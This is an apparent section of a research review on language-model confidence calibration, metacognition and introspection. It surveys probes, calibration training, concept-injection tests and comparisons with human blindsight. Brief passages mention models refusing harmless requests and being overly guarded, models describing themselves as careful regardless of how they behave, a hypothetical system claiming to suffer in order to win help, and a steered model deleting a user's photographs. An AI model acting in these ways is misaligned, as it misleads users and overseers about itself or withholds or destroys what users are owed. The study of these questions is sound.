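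A model's internal activity before it answers can still be a better guide to whether the answer will be right than its stated confidence. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly, using its activity after it had read the question. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence. They must therefore rely on more than the quirks of one dataset, but they could still be detecting how obscure a question is, which an outsider might also judge.

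In Kumaran's study, by contrast, a probe at the end of the question could hardly predict whether Gemma 4 would answer correctly (AUROC 0.53). The questions were all fairly obscure, which may have left few visible signs of difficulty. The model's later choice to commit or abstain was partly predictable at the end of the question (AUROC 0.68) and much more so after the answer (0.94). Features of the question may therefore explain some of the model's caution, but most of the information that predicts it appears only after the model has answered.

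Surface cues can mislead a model about itself even when it has just produced the text it is judging. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

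Confidence reports based on public cues can still help a user if they are accurate, but they don't show that the person or model has examined this particular answer. None of these studies gave people the same test, so it is unclear how much of human confidence would pass it.

### Training models to report confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state better confidence figures. For each training question, they sampled several answers and calculated how often the most common one appeared. They then set the target confidence to the proportion of answers with that consistency that were right. For example, if a model gives the same answer in seven samples out of ten, and answers that consistent are right 55% of the time, the training example would pair that answer with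 a confidence of about 0.55.

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini. For the first three sets, the model was trained on some questions and tested on others. A version trained on all three was then tested on the remaining sets.

| Test questions | AUROC2 before | AUROC2 after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
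| School maths | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so easier questions or better answers can't explain the higher AUROC2. The gains were smaller on new subjects, and calibration got worse on common misconceptions. One would expect this from training on consistency, because a model that has learned a popular error may repeat it every time.

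The improvement also depended on the form of the report. Training a model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right did not improve its numerical ratings, and training on ratings did little to improve these choices. If training had improved a single internal estimate behind both reports, both should have improved. Training on both tasks at once gave GPT-4.1-mini better ratings on new subjects than training on ratings alone, raising the combined AUROC2 from 0.73 to 0.76. Confidence training doesn't always work in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the planned version of its training failed on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, and only a later, unplanned variation succeeded.

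Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained a model's reports of what it knows against the actual correctness of its answers. They made many copies of the model with small random changes, then asked each copy a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether its answer was right. They then shifted the model towards the changes that had earned the most points. Because right answers earned a point of their own, the model could not get the top score by answering wrongly on purpose and then saying "no".

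They measured how well the "yes" and "no" replies separated right from wrong answers with type 2 d′, which treats right and wrong answers as the two stimuli in the usual d′ formula:

| Model | Type 2 d′ before | Type 2 d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
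| GPT 5.2, no extra training | 0.94 | – | 85.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extra training | 0.95 | – | 93.2% | – |

The result is clearest for the smallest model, because its replies became far more informative while its accuracy stayed about the same. For the other models, improved accuracy may explain part of the gain. The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than GPT 5.2 and said "yes" less often. According to the paper, GPT 5.2 said "yes" for 95% of the questions it got right and 77% of those it got wrong, compared with 71% and 31% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

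The gains carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English. Park and colleagues also taught a model fictional facts before training it to judge its knowledge of ordinary trivia, and its judgements about the fictional facts also improved. General knowledge of which topics are hard can't explain this improvement, since nobody outside the experiment had learned those facts. The model may have recognised names it had seen in training, but that would still be information about what this particular model had learned.

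### More valid, or only better fitted?

Even when training makes a model's confidence reports match its correctness, the reports may still depend on something else. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, examined what ten models learned from training to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 for untrained verbal confidence and 0.73 for a trained probe, although part of that difference may come from using a probe instead of a written number.

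On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed accuracy. On less familiar ones, it followed how strongly the model favoured any one option:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options)

If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence report that tracks consistency will therefore be high on consistent errors, which are the ones users most need to be warned about. In one case, where a Qwen model was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. That confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was far lower on many questions.

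The link between stated confidence and consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other datasets, whereas the link to accuracy came later and held mainly for questions similar to the training ones. This kind of training therefore seems to give models a real and fairly general signal about their answers, but not a general ability to recognise confident mistakes. Koriat's theory similarly ties people's confidence to how consistently their considerations favour an answer.

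A confidence report can still be valid if the model was trained to give it, just as a weather forecaster's "60%" can be valid even though forecasters learn from feedback. Its validity depends on whether it stays accurate when the regularities present in training no longer hold. In tests of this, the trained models did fairly well on new subjects and after learning new facts. They did poorly on confident errors, and also when the response format changed, unless they had been trained on both formats.

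Calibration training had narrower effects in people than in models. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants mostly seem to have shifted their numbers, while the models' AUROC2 also rose, which such a shift can't explain. But the models practised far more, on thousands of examples that changed the network directly, so this doesn't show that they learn the skill more easily. Comparing a trained model with untrained people would partly measure the effect of practice, and giving the people a feedback session first would make the comparison fairer.

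## Do accurate confidence reports vouch for anything else a system says about itself?

On current evidence, accurate confidence reports are only weak evidence that a system's other statements about itself are accurate. The argument for trusting those statements more is that a system whose stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones must have some information about its own workings and some way of putting it into words. But this assumes that whatever connects internal states to words for confidence also does so for habits, moods or pain. Most of the other self-reports that researchers have tested in language models have been inaccurate. None of the studies below tests whether the models with the best confidence reports also give the best reports of other kinds.

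### Confidence as a sign of awareness in people

Consciousness researchers have long used a similar argument about people. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, DB, who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he could see nothing in much of one half of his visual field. When they asked him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O far better than chance, but he insisted that he was only guessing. Researchers call this condition blindsight.

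Blindsight patients can use visual information without being confident in it, and their bets on their own answers reflect that lack of confidence. Many researchers therefore treat confidence that tracks accuracy as a sign of conscious seeing. Perez and Long cite a 2022 survey in which consciousness scientists chose their preferred ways of checking whether someone had consciously perceived something. Confidence in the answer was among the top four, along with asking whether the person saw it.

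One explanation comes from higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a person consciously sees a red light only if they have a visual state that carries information about the light and a higher-order state that represents them as seeing it. A blindsight patient would have the visual state but not the higher-order one. Confidence is also a judgement about one's own mental processing, so it seems a natural marker of the higher-order state.

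But confidence and awareness don't always go together. Someone looking at two lines of nearly equal length can see both clearly and have no idea which is longer. The reverse also happens. In 2013 Lucie Charles and colleagues briefly showed people digits that a mask made hard to see, and asked whether each was above or below five. Even when people said they hadn't seen the digit, they were somewhat better than chance at judging whether they had answered correctly. And a blindsight patient who learned from feedback that 80% of their guesses were right could say "80%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without seeing anything.

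A device that nobody thinks is conscious can be calibrated too. Suppose an image classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog", and z is the difference between its scores for the two. Its confidence in the higher-scoring answer is:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 1, a difference of 4 gives 98% confidence. If the classifier is right on only 88% of such images, an engineer can set T to 2 so that the same difference gives 88%. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that fitting this one number on labelled examples removes much of the miscalibration in modern neural networks. Changing T doesn't change the classifier's answers or give it any new information about itself.

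Rescaling can't produce metacognitive sensitivity, because on a two-way choice it leaves the order of the confidence values unchanged. But an ordinary classifier often has some sensitivity anyway, since its scores tend to be closer together on the images it gets wrong. So neither property shows that a system is aware of anything, although a lack of sensitivity would be a reason to doubt that it monitors its answers.

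### From questions with answers to questions without

Perez and Long don't assume that a model that reports its confidence accurately can also report pain accurately. They propose training the model on many other questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether it could do a given task, what it would reply to a given prompt, or which part of the input most influenced its answer. Researchers would then test it on whole categories of question left out of the training. If it did well, they would ask about desires, pain and consciousness.

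A model could also answer such questions from general knowledge, as when it repeats what philosophers have written about AI. To estimate how much introspection adds, Perez and Long would train a second model on matched questions that don't need it. One model would learn to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and the other "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" Researchers would then compare:

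ratio = chance that the first model reports the state / chance that the second model does

If the first model reported having desires in 30% of replies and the second in 10%, the ratio would be 3, which Perez and Long would count as introspective evidence for desires. But training a model to talk about itself might also make it more likely to claim any property it is asked about. Questions about states it clearly lacks, such as hunger, would help detect this.

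The main assumption is that accuracy carries over from questions that can be checked to questions that can't. A model may have learned to apply the word "uncertainty" to itself correctly, but it doesn't follow that it can do the same with "desire". Success on the held-out categories makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't test it, because researchers can only hold out categories that have an answer key.

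Perez and Long give several reasons why accuracy about confidence might not carry over to other self-reports. The training text and human raters could still influence what the model says about feelings, for example in a romantic chatbot whose users like to hear it express emotion. A system that pursues goals might also claim to suffer to get people to help it. Removing all text about feelings from the training data would reduce that text's influence, but could leave the model unable to discuss feelings.

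Training might also create the state that researchers want to detect. Some theories hold that consciousness consists partly in a system modelling its own states, which is roughly what the model is trained to do. A trained model's report of being conscious, even if true, might then be no evidence that the model was conscious before training. Perez and Long point out that a denial would be easier to interpret, since this training could only have made consciousness more likely.

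### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested self-reports about habits, which other people can observe. In earlier studies, models' results on human personality tests predicted their behaviour poorly, perhaps because the tests asked about human traits. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and had each of 25 models answer every item 30 times. The answers formed five traits, and the models described themselves very consistently on them.

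Contreras then gave the same models 20 everyday prompts and collected 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the five traits, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and people's ratings | People's ratings and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
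| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Noisy ratings alone don't explain the low figures for self-description. The ratings of guardedness (how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses) were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest figure, but a model's description of its own verbosity hardly predicted how many words it wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

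With only 25 models, each correlation is uncertain, and 20 prompts may not have brought out every habit. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of statements to agree with, the resulting ranking of the models was unrelated to the ranking from the statements. Perez and Long would count such inconsistency against the reports, regardless of how the models behaved.

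The test also differs from a test of confidence because it compares models with one another, rather than comparing a single model's answers. A model might know that it is more cautious about medicine than about cooking and still not know whether to rate "I tend to be cautious" a 3 or a 4. People have the same difficulty with personality tests, and their self-descriptions best match other people's descriptions of them on traits that are easy to see and carry little praise or blame. Verbosity is such a trait. Guardedness is also easy to see, but Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as careful however they behave.

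### A human questionnaire without an answer key

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models on 15 abilities that they group under "awareness", and gave 36 people a shorter version of the tests. One of the 15 scores comes from the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale, a questionnaire developed for people. Respondents rate 18 statements from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). One statement is about recognising and accepting one's limitations when dealing with problems.

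The test gives higher scores to models that rate themselves higher. Li and colleagues reason that people or models with poor metacognition typically lack access to their own states, so a high rating is often evidence of real ability. But the test doesn't check the ratings, so a model that claimed every ability "almost always" would get full marks. Models that rated themselves highly also tended to do worse on most of the other abilities, which doesn't support taking the ratings at face value. It could mean that better models rate themselves more modestly, or that the questionnaire measures willingness to agree with flattering statements.

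The benchmark also scores stated confidence as 1 minus the expected calibration error. It combines this with the questionnaire and a reasoning test into one metacognition score. A model can therefore raise that score by describing itself more favourably, without judging its answers any better.

The human comparison is also weak. The lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and 50.6% on self-awareness. But part of the self-awareness score is for recognising one's own writing, and Li and colleagues gave every person 100% on that part after three people got everything right in a pilot. For confidence, each person answered only 15 questions, so few that even a perfectly calibrated person who spread their answers evenly over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would have an average calibration error of about 0.19 by chance.

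### Does a model know which words were its own?

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a list of words. The prompt paired some of them with a second word, and the model had to make one up for the rest. The model then reported whether it or the prompt had supplied each second word, which can be checked exactly, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

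When the question came straight after each pair, the models recognised their own words every time. When it came only after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they were right about 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Half the words came from each source, so they were right about 57% of the time overall, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Their answers mostly reflected a tendency to attribute words to the user.

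In the immediate test, the models were more confident when they were right. After the delay, their accuracy fell, and being right no longer reliably predicted higher confidence once the researchers controlled for model and test conditions. So even with the same models and the same kind of question, a good confidence score in one setup doesn't guarantee a good one in another.

### Can models detect changes inside themselves?

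Researchers can also create an internal state in a model and ask the model about it, so they know the correct answer in a way that psychologists studying humans do not. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "dust" produces in the network, subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the difference back while the model was answering a different prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

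Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. This is fairly strong evidence that some reports depend on the internal state they describe, though the model failed on most trials.

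The successful replies also contained claims that nobody could check. After an injection of the concept "constellations", the model described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly". Lindsey regards only the detection and the name of the concept as verified, and warns that the rest may be made up. So one accurate statement in a reply doesn't show that the rest of the reply is accurate.

Other models can also detect an injection without identifying the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model often detected injections and gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. Detection also depends on the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model studied detected 242 of 500 concepts in at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often.

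In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no such ability in eight smaller models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered parts of each network and asked the model whether anything had changed. Across more than 78,000 measurements, the answers separated real changes from sham ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). A simple probe of the network's activity detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was present. The models, prompts and kinds of change all differed from Lindsey's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

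Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had changed something (AUROC 0.647). This supports the idea that confidence ratings can carry information about a model's internal state. It also counts against using them as evidence that a model's other reports are accurate, because the confidence rating changed while the answer did not.

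### A test of whether accurate self-reports generalise

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) is the closest test of Perez and Long's assumption. Other researchers had found a pattern of activity by comparing a model's responses to descriptions of pain with its responses to descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this "pain" pattern to three models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing.

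The models almost never chose pain. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never did so in 2,880 trials. Yet a probe could distinguish the pain pattern from the sadness pattern with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the model was about to answer. The pattern also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and 16% to 29% of trials with the sadness pattern.

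However, "pain" may be the wrong name for the pattern. When Ferrara had Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences while the pattern was active, the model often wrote words such as "guilty" and "stupid", but never a word for physical pain. So a model that didn't choose "pain" might have been right. But the models usually answered that nothing had changed, which was wrong whatever the pattern is called. None of this shows that the models feel pain.

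Ferrara then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to report six patterns (pain, fear, joy, ocean, bread and a random one). On new tasks, both reported these six correctly every time. For five patterns left out of training (sadness, anger, calm, music and another random one), Llama never gave the right name and Qwen did so in at most 6% of trials. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time, and Llama did so in 80% of trials. Pain is the trained pattern most similar to sadness.

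This suggests that training on checkable states can make a model report other states falsely as well as fail to report them. A model trained to report uncertainty might, when asked about distress, report distress because it is uncertain. But the training never rewarded the names of the five new patterns, so the models may have learned not to use those names. Qwen did better when asked how it felt right now, naming anger correctly in 51% of trials. Perez and Long also have in mind training far more varied than six patterns, which nobody has tried at scale.

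Confidence training transfers somewhat better. The models that Park and colleagues trained could also judge their knowledge of newly learned fictional facts, but this was the same kind of report on new material. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the kind of report from rating one answer to choosing between two questions, most of the benefit of training disappeared.

### How much should a good confidence score count?

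Lindsey sets out four conditions for a report to show introspection, which help show what a good confidence score does and doesn't establish. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. That dependence must be internal, rather than come from the model reading its own output. And the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it, instead of just turning an impulse into words. Lindsey did not test the last condition directly.

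A good confidence score establishes only the first of these. A model that rated its answers by topic would meet the first but not the second. In experiments on Gemma 3, changing the model's internal activity just after an answer changed its later confidence rating, which supports the second and third for that model. This is the best case for treating confidence as evidence of self-monitoring, though it concerns only one kind of state.

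An invented example shows how far this should change someone's mind. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a general ability to report its own states. They expect a model with that ability to pass a confidence test 90% of the time, and a model without it to pass 60% of the time, because topic cues and calibration training are often enough. If the model passes:

chance of the general ability = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

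If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 3%. Passing is weak evidence because a model can easily pass in other ways. A pass would be stronger evidence if the test controlled for them. For example, if a model without the ability passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 50%.

Failing a test of its self-reports doesn't show that a system lacks the states in question. Perez and Long give the example of a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". The parrot can probably feel pain, even though what it says is no evidence either way.

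Someone who regards confidence as only a useful statistical signal can accept all of this. To them, a model's "80%" is like a weather forecast about the model's own answers, and its accuracy is no reason to believe the model about anything else. This view explains the calibrated classifier well, but it is less convincing for a model whose ratings use private information about its answers, since an outside forecaster wouldn't have that information. Even then, a model with private information about whether a fact is right may have none about its motives or feelings.

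People's self-reports have a similar gap. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They sometimes secretly handed people the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and often explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. They could presumably judge whether their answers to quiz questions were right about as well as anyone else, but that didn't make their explanations true.

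We usually believe that someone is in pain because they have a body like ours, an injury or illness that would hurt us, and behaviour that fits, such as limping or asking for painkillers. A language model has no such body, and it has learned from human text how people in pain talk, so even a very good score on a calibration test would leave most of these reasons missing.
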